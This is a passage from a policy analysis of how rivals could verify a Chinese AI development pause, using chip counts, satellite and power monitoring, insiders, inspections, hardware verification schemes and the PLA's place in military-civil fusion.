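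SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if it made no other advanced chips. Huawei's output is far lower because it is short of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. By Epoch's estimate, about 510,000 of this year's chips, a third of the total, depend on memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Outsiders have never counted this memory, so if there is more of it than they assume, Huawei could make more chips than they expect.

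Even a good count goes out of date quickly, because the world's new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's smuggling estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

### What the uncounted chips could train

Companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs. Wasil and colleagues put the biggest runs of 2024 at about 10^25 operations, and 10^27 is a plausible round figure for the biggest today. At the chip speed assumed for the Berkeley draft treaty, 100,000 H100s would take 116 days to complete a run of 10^27 operations.

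Chip records cannot rule out a secret frontier training run in China today. The low and high estimates of smuggled chips differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 such runs at once. Even the low estimate would be enough for nearly three.

The comparison makes a secret run look easier than it would be. Many smuggled chips went to scattered buyers, some of whom ordered only 200 or 300 at a time, and a state would have to take them from companies that are using them. Totals in H100-equivalents also don't show differences in quality. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* imagines two countries with two million H100-equivalents each, one of which relies on many weak chips and would struggle to use them together on a frontier model. A lab also needs computing power for experiments and for running its models, not just for the final training run. At the end of 2025,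 the American lab xAI had roughly as much computing power in total as Epoch thinks smugglers had brought into China.

### Buildings, cooling and electricity

A large AI data center is hard to mistake from above because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat that the operator must remove. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes how Epoch has followed one such site in Inner Mongolia since workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch could tell that the first building was running by June 2025 because satellite images showed blurred colors on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades are turning. Water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside were further evidence, and a local government notice helped date a later building.

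By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and used 170 megawatts. Its Huawei chips need about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice as much as Nvidia's H100 servers. A secret project that relied on Chinese chips would therefore be easier to spot than one with the same computing power that used smuggled American chips.

Huawei was not trying to hide this site. The next table shows that smaller sites are harder to find even when nobody disguises them. Its descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and its training times follow from the speed used above.

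| H100-equivalents at the site | Power needed | What shows from above | Time for a run of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large cooling plant | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers that look too big for the building | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 317 years |

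Data centers below about 10 megawatts are much harder to detect. A program Joshua Clymer wrote to spot data centers in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that if a state is actively hiding its sites, nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

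For now, any site that satellites are likely to miss is too small to train a frontier model alone in a useful amount of time. Two trends are weakening that limit. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at spreading one run across many sites, such as 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to reveal it. Training is also becoming more efficient. If the number of operations needed keeps falling by two-thirds a year, then by the end of 2029 a site with 10,000 chips could take six weeks to match the results of a run that needs 10^27 operations today.

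Analysts also have to tell secret sites from the many ordinary ones. China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, along with 60 specialized AI computing centers, according to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) used open sources to map more than 250 AI data centers that Chinese companies and governments had built or announced. A large new site missing from such maps would attract attention. But a photograph of a known site cannot show which model its chips are training, or for whom. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as one method among several.

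Electricity use could help distinguish AI sites from warehouses and offices. A data center draws a large, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst can also use a site's energy consumption to estimate roughly how many operations its chips could have performed. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and individual cryptocurrency mines in the United States have reached 500 megawatts.

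The bigger difficulty is covering China, where state companies run the grid. A foreign government would need their cooperation or a spy to get the readings for one building. There may be indirect signs. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, unusually long delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers would suggest that China was quietly keeping them for its own data centers. Long delivery times could also result from high demand, so they would be a reason to look harder rather than evidence of a violation.

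Observers can also suspect more than the images show. Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a vast military complex near the capital might hide an AI data center. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government with a secret program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it means the absence of evidence can never clear the site, and Washington reasoned about Iraq in much the same way.

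### Messages, researchers and insiders

Intercepted communications, such as an order to resume training or an engineer's complaint about a failed run, could reveal what the chips are for, which photographs can't. AI Frontiers argues that AI labs are poor at keeping secrets from governments because employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company messaging systems, and because spies can bribe or hack their way in.

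Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how well those agencies can read Chinese labs' messages, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not try to estimate it. American agencies may know a great deal about DeepSeek but very little about an army laboratory. Intercepts are also easy to misread, as the Iraqi order about "nerve agents" showed. A government with a reliable intercept may also be unable to show it to allies without losing the source.

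The movements of researchers could reveal a hidden project. Few people have led the training of a frontier model, and most of them publish papers, speak at conferences and change jobs openly. If several disappeared from public life at once, foreign colleagues would probably notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals, and he correctly warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

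In China today, such signs would be harder to interpret. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports, yet the company still releases models, so travel limits alone don't indicate a secret project. Researchers also stop publishing when their employer wants to protect a commercial advantage. Scher and Thiergart think tracking key personnel could be promising, but it raises privacy and sovereignty problems, and outsiders can track only people whose names they already know.

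Insiders can answer nearly any question about a project, including what its leaders intend. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective because they can check many kinds of claim, from how a lab trained a model to how many chips a factory made. But the best precedents come from open societies. In the United States, whistleblowers in securities cases can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three shared $83 million after exposing misconduct at Merrill Lynch. A Chinese engineer would have to get the information, and probably their family, out of the country before collecting any reward.

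Chinese insiders sometimes talk. Remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, leaked in 2026, and the transcript detailed the company's computing resources and the performance of Huawei's systems, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. No satellite could have supplied those details. But leaking company information is much less dangerous than exposing a state secret, so this leak is weak evidence of whether anyone would reveal an undeclared military project.

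*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether an AI company could hide a sudden leap in its models' abilities, notes that leaks become more likely as the leap grows and more people know about it. The essay is about companies in general, and a closed state would have harsher ways of keeping employees quiet. The Soviet Union hid the size of its huge germ weapons program until Pasechnik defected. Insiders are therefore the best source of evidence when they come forward, but nobody can predict when they will.

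### When the model releases stop

Rivals currently have an unusually good view of Chinese progress because many leading Chinese labs release open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run it. American researchers can test the model on their own computers for as long as they like, without relying on the developer's claims. By running the same tests on each release, they can track how quickly Chinese models are improving and how far they are behind American ones.

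A released model reveals less about how it was trained than about what it can do. Tech Buzz China examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Outsiders can test that model, but they can't tell from the file alone which chips were used to train it. Copying American models may also make a lab look more capable than its own research would.

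A released model shows only the minimum a lab can do, because the lab may be keeping a better one to itself. If China announced a pause and one of its labs then released a much stronger model, rivals would have good evidence of a violation, unless the lab had finished training it before the pause. If no stronger model appeared, rivals couldn't tell from releases alone whether the labs had stopped work or only stopped publishing.

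Developers might also have stopped publishing for reasons unrelated to a pause. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible futures for a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which alarmed governments with its hacking ability. The developer might release it with little interference. Ministries might get it first, followed by trusted companies and, to a limited extent, consumers. Or it might stay inside labs and ministries, and foreigners would hear only rumors. In the last two futures, foreigners would lose much of what they can now measure while development continued at full speed.

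A halt in model releases is weak evidence that a state has really paused development. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a declared pause is real. Suppose also that an honest state would certainly stop releasing stronger models, and that a cheating one would do so nine times in ten. When the releases stop, the rival's confidence should rise only to 43%. China could make a pause more credible by continuing to let foreigners test its latest models, but a cheating state could offer older models for testing and hide its newer ones.

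### How good the search would have to be

There are no firm public estimates of how likely a secret AI project is to be found, or of how long finding it would take. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has addressed a related question in its "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow down. It estimated that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the group's monitoring policies well.

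The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so those percentages would amount to between 22,000 and 310,000. The upper end is enough for three frontier runs at once. In the scenario the world has far more chips, and the group's median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. *Additional research for Plan A* says the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. The estimate also covers what a state could hide when the deal began, not the chance that somebody would discover the project later.

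A rival can work out how good a search would have to be, even without knowing how good it is. Suppose again that the rival gives the pause a 40% chance of being real, and that its agencies then look for a secret project and find nothing. In the first version of the earlier game, it needed to be two-thirds confident before holding back. It reaches that level only if the search would have caught a cheater at least two-thirds of the time. With a one-in-three chance of missing a cheater, its confidence after an empty search is

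0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3.

If the search would have caught a cheater only half the time, finding nothing would raise the rival's confidence in the slowdown to 57%, and the rival should keep racing.

Several mediocre detection methods can work well together. Three methods that each had a one-in-three chance of catching a cheater would together catch one 70% of the time if they failed independently. The actual chance would probably be lower, because the methods would tend to miss the same projects. A project small enough to escape satellites also uses less electricity and employs fewer people who might talk.

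Current search methods are better at detecting large hidden AI projects than small ones. A single secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need so much power, cooling and staff that a two-in-three chance of detection within a year or two seems plausible. The public evidence does not support that much confidence for a site a tenth as large in a country trying to hide it, and research on a handful of chips would be nearly invisible from outside.

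This calculation assumes that the search never raises a false alarm about an honest state. In practice it sometimes would, because steady power loads, guarded buildings and silent researchers all have innocent explanations. If an honest state had a one-in-five chance of setting off an alarm, the search would have to catch a cheater at least 73% of the time before an empty result could make the rival two-thirds confident that the state was honest. If the search caught cheaters only two-thirds of the time, with the same chance of a false alarm, one alarm in six would be false. An honest state that set off an alarm would have a strong reason to let foreigners visit the suspected building.

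## What inspectors inside labs and data centers could establish

That state might also have good reasons to keep foreigners out. Inspectors who came to confirm that a hall of chips was idle could learn how the building was guarded, who rented the floor above, or how short of chips the country was. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that the access that proves a state's compliance may also show its rival how to hurt it.

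### How much access is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between one state that could arm in secret and another that could respond by arming or attacking. Arming and fighting are wasteful, so both would do better with a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and the second rewards it. Leaving out their discount for future gains, the first state will comply only if

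(s + t(1 − s))R ≥ sG − k.

Here s is the chance that a round of secret work succeeds, t is the chance that the other side detects work that hasn't succeeded yet, and k is what the work costs. R is the reward that the cheater would forfeit even if it succeeded, because everyone could then see the new weapon. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it had been caught and punished.

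With invented values of 2 for R, 10 for G and 0.2 for k, the other side needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting secret work if that work has a one-in-ten chance of success per round. If the chance of success is one in five, the other side needs at least a seven-in-eight chance of detecting it. Faster AI progress would therefore require closer inspection even if nothing else changed.

Access also has an upper limit. The more inspectors see, the better their government would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If that point came when inspectors had a 60% chance of detecting cheating, the two states could control the slower technology but not the faster one. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, there would be no upper limit, and Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would then always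 be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Inspections that show a state is keeping an agreement can also expose its weaknesses, and this tradeoff appeared in Iraq's disarmament, the years between the world wars and the Cold War. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections because they would reveal what the minister in charge of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept the same terms at its own plants. A missile treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections, for example to monitoring at the factory gate in Votkinsk, and Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence.

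The tradeoff is usually harsher for a closed state. In an open society, newspapers have already printed much of what a visiting inspector might notice. A closed government hides the condition of the economy, corruption among officials and quarrels within the army, so an inspector can learn far more by accident. This secrecy also makes rivals more dependent on inspections, which means they need inspections most in the countries where the government has the strongest reason to fear them.

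### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) sorts 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy depend on them. Governments have hardly ever agreed to limit technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Inspectors would have to look closely to distinguish the uses, and wherever they looked they would see other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in this "dead zone" and suggest that governments limit how they use such technologies instead of what they build.

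Following that advice would mean giving up on a pause, because limits on use, like the Shenzhen pledge on military decisions, don't restrict training. But Vaynman and Volpe were writing mainly about military AI, and a general pause avoids part of the difficulty. An inspector enforcing a ban on large training runs doesn't have to determine whether a model is meant for the army or for online shopping, because the ban covers both. The inspector still has to distinguish training from running models for customers, and may still see unrelated secrets.

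In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that pessimism about inspections overlooks ways of checking a computation without exposing the data. They also expect visits to data centers to reveal little beyond the layout, chips and cables that inspectors come to see. Visits would reveal more if the chips shared a site with military equipment, so they advise governments to keep the two apart.

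A lab's code, messages and unreleased models are much more sensitive than its data halls. The main proposals for checking a lab's activities differ in how much of this material they would expose.

### Reading the lab's own records

Under whole-lab inspection, proposed in AI Frontiers in August 2026, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips were doing, which would let them see about as much as a company's head of security. According to the proposal, labs already log their experiments and computing jobs, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could have AI agents search this material for possible violations, and could question employees and examine equipment themselves.

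With that much access, inspectors could check limits that can't be verified by metering power. To enforce a ban on AI systems designing their own successors, they would start with the jobs using the most compute and check whether any were research into stronger models. They could check how long AI agents worked without supervision, how much compute the company spent running models for its own use, and whether a person had approved each training run. They could also monitor post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training, by comparing the model's abilities before and after and examining what the data trained it to do. A rule could then allow work on medicine or on resistance to misuse while forbidding large general gains in ability.

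IFP doubted that anyone could check a rule that depends on a developer's purpose. Inspectors who read months of developers' messages would have some evidence of that purpose, although developers who knew inspectors were reading might choose their words carefully. Inventing months of consistent messages, code changes and computing records for hundreds of employees would be much harder than writing one false report, so a state that wanted to cheat would more likely do the forbidden work somewhere else, with different staff.

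AI Frontiers argues that this exposure would do little harm, because rival governments can already steal labs' secrets easily. That fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which inspections do no harm if they reveal only what the rival already knows. Harack and colleagues accept the logic but warn that governments can't count on spies to give both sides a reliable view of each other's work. A secret also keeps some of its value to its owner when rivals get only fragments of it, months late.

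American labs also have more to lose from inspection. They are ahead, so Chinese inspectors could learn more from them than American inspectors could learn in China. After a two-year pause, Chinese labs might restart with American methods as well as their own. Washington may therefore have a stronger commercial reason than Beijing to refuse whole-lab inspection, although discussions of it tend to focus on whether Beijing would allow it.

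### Checking the work without reading it

Technical monitoring is supposed to answer the inspector's question while the lab keeps its code and models private. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Equipment that both governments have examined, either in the chips or in the network, produces a cryptographic commitment for the work being done. This is a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the data without revealing them.
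2. The lab later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both governments helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprint, so the lab cannot substitute a more innocent version.
4. They then run the inspecting government's tests, and only the result leaves the building, such as whether a training run stayed within the limit.

The neutral center would serve as a trusted third party, which Coe and Vaynman suggest as one way to ease the tradeoff. Both governments would have to trust the machines, but their engineers could take the equipment apart first, an inspection that isn't possible with a human intermediary.

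*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It draws partly on interviews with 18 experts.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of what they ran | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough; replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion |
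| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The most thorough versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and trusted chips rerun samples of it | Several technical problems are unsolved; precise readings might take one sensor per chip, or millions in all |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Could start soon; results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
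| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon; results depend on how well employees can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use; other countries find the results hard to check |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually work alone, but they expect a determined state could get around the three hardware layers until much more research and testing is done. Chips that report on themselves are also a problem between rivals, because American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's chips to report accurately, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's. Separate devices avoid this problem because they can be simple and made for the purpose, so both governments can examine them. They can also be fitted to chips already in use.

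Rerunning samples can be efficient. If a lab splits the record of a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 20 of them, inspectors who rerun 100 chosen at random have about an 88% chance of picking at least one false segment. They would need further tests to catch a false record constructed to seem correct when rerun.

Inspectors would find it harder to show that the record leaves nothing out, because small measurement errors at each site could add up across a country. Suppose sensors can measure a site's total computing only to within 5%. A site with 100,000 H100s could then hide the work of 5,000, which would need more than six years to complete a run of 10^27 operations. But 20 such sites could together hide the work of 100,000 chips, enough to finish the run in 116 days if the developer could spread it across all of them. Harack and colleagues assume developers will be able to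 do this with little loss of efficiency.

Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install the separate devices in as little as several months of focused work, but that work on a complete system would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps several years, before full-scale checking. They judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. AI Frontiers says a slowdown could start as soon as politicians want one. The two estimates are compatible because whole-lab inspection avoids the wait by giving up most of the secrecy that the devices are meant to protect.

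Work published in 2026 is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper for a machine learning conference in Seoul, proposes taking the fingerprint at the link between a data center and the outside world, which would leave far fewer points to monitor than putting a device on every chip. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip to check what it was doing. Researchers have recordings for such tests of training hidden inside work declared as serving customers, the disguise that worries IFP. Amodo, the company behind the one-rack pilot, supplied the equipment. Monitoring 100,000 chips in a building run by a government that wants the monitoring to fail would be much harder than this experiment on one chip.

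Verification would probably have to start with human inspectors, with the devices added as they were shown to work. Inspectors can't watch everything, because there are millions of AI chips and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, physical inspection is labor-intensive and not continuous. Harack and colleagues would have inspectors check all the hardware at a site once, return after repairs or when something looked suspicious, and make random visits.

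### From declared sites to the whole country

Inspectors could do all this perfectly and still miss a building that nobody had told them about. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four questions: whether the declared work took place as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared chips did any other work, and whether there are other chips elsewhere. Inspectors inside a lab are well placed to answer the first three but have only indirect evidence on the fourth.

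Inspectors could gather some useful indirect evidence by following random samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, comparing purchases with what is in the racks, and checking building plans for hidden rooms. But if they found 1.5 million H100-equivalents at declared Chinese sites, public estimates of China's total would still leave between zero and 1.3 million unaccounted for.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem with undeclared nuclear work. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the agency evaluates a country's whole nuclear program, not only the plants it has declared. Its analysts compare the government's reports, the findings of inspections and other fieldwork, and information from all other sources, including news, scientific papers and other governments. They reach a conclusion roughly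 once a year.

Nuclear inspectors start with a plant's itemized list of its nuclear material, which they check against their own measurements to see whether any is missing. They also use a database that collects news and research about nuclear work twice a day, and an analyst for each country reviews the entries. To hide an undeclared plant, a government therefore also has to keep it out of trade records, job histories and journals.

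The same approach could work for AI. If a Chinese institute declared no chips but published an experiment that used 5,000, analysts would have reason to ask where the chips were. They could also compare a lab's declared staff with the people who had recently left its other projects, or the chips in a province with the electrical equipment its data centers had bought. None of these comparisons would prove a violation, but a secret project would have to avoid discrepancies in all of them to escape suspicion.

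A clean evaluation means that inspectors judge the evidence to fit the declaration. As in South Africa, it cannot prove that nothing is missing. The nuclear agency also depends heavily on national intelligence services, which Baker and colleagues note have often alerted it to violations. An AI agency would probably depend on them too, and Beijing would have reason to distrust a tip from the CIA.

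Krawec maps 24 of the agency's tools onto AI. Independent researchers could soon build an open database of AI news, papers and chip shipments, because they wouldn't need permission. Krawec considers compulsory inventories of data center hardware much less feasible for now, since no international body has the power to demand them.

### Whether a closed state would let them in

Chinese officials might accept a count of the chips in a commercial data center, which would reveal little beyond how many chips China has. They would be more likely to object to inspectors reading a lab's internal messages. These could include instructions from censors or work for the police, which Beijing would want to hide even if the lab wasn't training a forbidden model. American labs that do classified work would have similar objections, and military sites would be even harder to inspect.

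Iraq shows how such a secret can ruin an inspection. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing Iraq's weapons programs and protecting Saddam Hussein. To confirm that the programs had ended, inspectors needed access to the people and buildings that protected Saddam while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to presidential palaces or sites connected with the office. Coe and Vaynman think postwar investigators put too much weight on Saddam's wish to deter Iran and too little on his fear that inspections would expose him to the United States.

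A government's willingness to accept inspectors can change with its politics. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise is an obvious example, so even if China refused inspectors under Xi, a successor might accept them.

### Whether the staff could speak freely

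Inspectors would meet employees who know things the logs don't record. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors regularly in person, and that they have anonymous ways to report and financial rewards for doing so. If everyone routinely attends the meetings, the security services can't identify a whistleblower just by seeing who went. Limiting the questions to an agreed list would protect unrelated secrets.

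These arrangements help an employee who is willing to talk, but they don't remove the danger to that person's family. Harack and colleagues see severe limits to relying on staff when the stakes are high, because the state can keep witnesses away from inspectors or assign the forbidden work only to people it trusts.

Inspectors are more likely to hear about a violation if more people know of it. In an invented example, each employee who knows has an independent one-in-500 chance per year of revealing it, deliberately or by a slip. If 300 employees knew, inspectors would have a 45% chance of hearing about it within a year. If 30 knew, the chance would be 6%. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over more of the work of building AI, which would reduce the number of people who need to know. Interviews are therefore likely to be most valuable early in a pause, while the technical tools are still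 immature.

### What a refusal would tell a rival

American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting its regime. A refusal is informative only if an honest state would be much less likely to refuse than a cheating one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that China's pause is real and asks to read a lab's internal messages. If an honest government would refuse half the time and a cheating one 90% of the time, a refusal should lower the rival's confidence only to 27%. If the rival asks to count the chips in a commercial data center, and an honest government would refuse just 5% of the time while a cheating one would still refuse 90% of the time, a refusal should lower the rival's confidence to less than 4%.

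Governments are therefore less likely to refuse narrow requests, and a refusal reveals more when it happens. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal as a violation, and that nuclear inspections already treat a lack of cooperation as a sign of a deeper violation. That rule is reasonable when inspectors ask to count chips. It is dangerous when they ask to search everything a lab has written, because an honest government could be found in violation for protecting an unrelated secret. Such a government should be able to address the inspectors' suspicion another way, for example by cutting the power to a suspected data hall while they watch the meter from outside.

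## Would a civilian slowdown in China bind the military?

Many of the secrets inspectors might come across are military, so the easiest pause for Beijing to offer would cover only its companies. Even if inspectors confirmed that DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other commercial labs had stopped training stronger models, a rival would still want to know whether China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had stopped too.

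American officials often assume that, because of military-civil fusion, the PLA has whatever Chinese companies have. That assumption can support opposite conclusions. If the PLA gets its AI from companies, stopping the companies also slows the PLA. But if the PLA can use the companies' chips and engineers whenever it likes, a halt may just move the work to a building that inspectors can't enter.

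### From Deng's arms factories to Xi's commissions

Chinese leaders have been trying to bring the civilian and military sectors together for decades. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, both to help the economy and to make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to defense policy, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). In addition to Deng's goals, Xi wants the armed forces to draw on civilian technology and private firms to compete for military contracts. Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less in public, but its aims have stayed much the same.

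Xi also set up a central commission to oversee the policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the armed forces' own "rapid response groups", which since 2018 have looked for useful commercial technology in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an and put its makers in touch with military users.

### Who could order the PLA to stop

China's civilian ministries and its armed forces have separate chains of command. The ministries answer to the State Council, the country's cabinet. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator that handles much of AI policy, formally answers to the State Council too, but it also works under a Party commission. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, and no ministry can give it orders. The Party leadership is above both chains of command, and Xi Jinping heads the Party and the military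 commission.

A foreign government negotiating a pause might be talking to officials who can't commit the PLA to it. Asia Society warns that China's foreign and commerce ministries can take part in talks but have no authority to make the military and security agencies comply. Commerce officials could perhaps arrange a halt for companies, but only Xi could extend it to the PLA.

The signatures on the order could help rivals judge whether it was meant to cover the military. In 2023 the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly issued China's regulations on drone flights. A pause issued by both bodies would at least nominally cover the PLA, whereas a notice from the internet regulator would not. Joint signatures would clarify what Beijing had promised, but they would not be evidence of compliance.

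### What Chinese AI law leaves out

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures of July 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The regulator's filing system, which Asia Society calls the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services, includes security assessments for developers of large models. But the 2023 measures do not cover a model kept inside a lab, even if it is far more capable than a public chatbot that they do cover.

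Other laws explicitly treat military matters separately. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, and the Data Security Law of 2021 does the same for military data. These clauses show that Chinese legislators usually leave the military to write its own rules, which foreigners may never see, but the clauses don't give the PLA permission to train any AI model it likes.

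Beijing could therefore use its existing rules to produce what would look from abroad like a pause. If the regulator stopped approving new models for public use, releases in China would dwindle while training continued, even at the companies. A real halt would need a new rule that applied to training.

### What the PLA buys

The best public evidence on the PLA's suppliers comes from its own contract notices. McFaul and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified 1,560 contract winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two.

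Of those 338 organizations, 243 were firms that reported no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But state-owned companies won larger contracts, worth about $747,000 on average, compared with $170,000 for firms reporting no state ownership. State-owned companies won $243 million in total, compared with $101 million for those firms and $43 million for research institutions. Eleven of the 15 most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company.

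These figures leave out classified contracts, and more than a quarter of the notices give no price. A firm that reports no state ownership may still have hidden ties to the state. The label "AI-related" covers drones, virtual reality and factory robots as well as language models.

The contracts are mostly for putting AI to use, which matters more for judging a pause. All the notices with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, about a fifth of the value of the Nvidia chips in the Supermicro smuggling case. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for bids from the same two years. Most had fairly small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which are reasonable for a prototype but not enough to train a frontier model. The notices are good evidence that the PLA wants AI from civilians, but they provide almost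 no evidence on whether it has a secret frontier program, because the PLA would be very unlikely to advertise for bidders on one.

The PLA often asks for commercial models by name. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reports that in August 2025 one unit wanted a system using DeepSeek to translate documents, extract information and analyze flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

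Two US House committees found more examples in a November 2026 investigation, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes. One project required four families of Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, to run on a military network with no internet connection. A July notice requested DeepSeek for a cyber training range, with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used the model.

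Some Chinese military researchers have doubts about these tools. Experts at an artillery academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too big for small drones and found that a smaller model sometimes chose targets too aggressively, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

### How complete fusion is

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that fusion was still mostly an aspiration, contrary to the view that it had already happened. They took the leadership's constant attention to it as a sign that progress was too slow. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of the country's private high-tech firms did defense work, mainly in supporting roles, up from under 1% in 2010. State-owned arms makers guarded their monopolies. Companies with foreign investors,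 including many leading technology firms, could not get the licenses needed to take part fully.

Kania and Laskai found no law requiring Chinese companies to share technology with the military, although Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, had said they must do so "under penalty of law". They thought the Party could still force a company to hand over a particular technology. But companies can comply reluctantly. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi printed the data on paper, which made it much harder to use.

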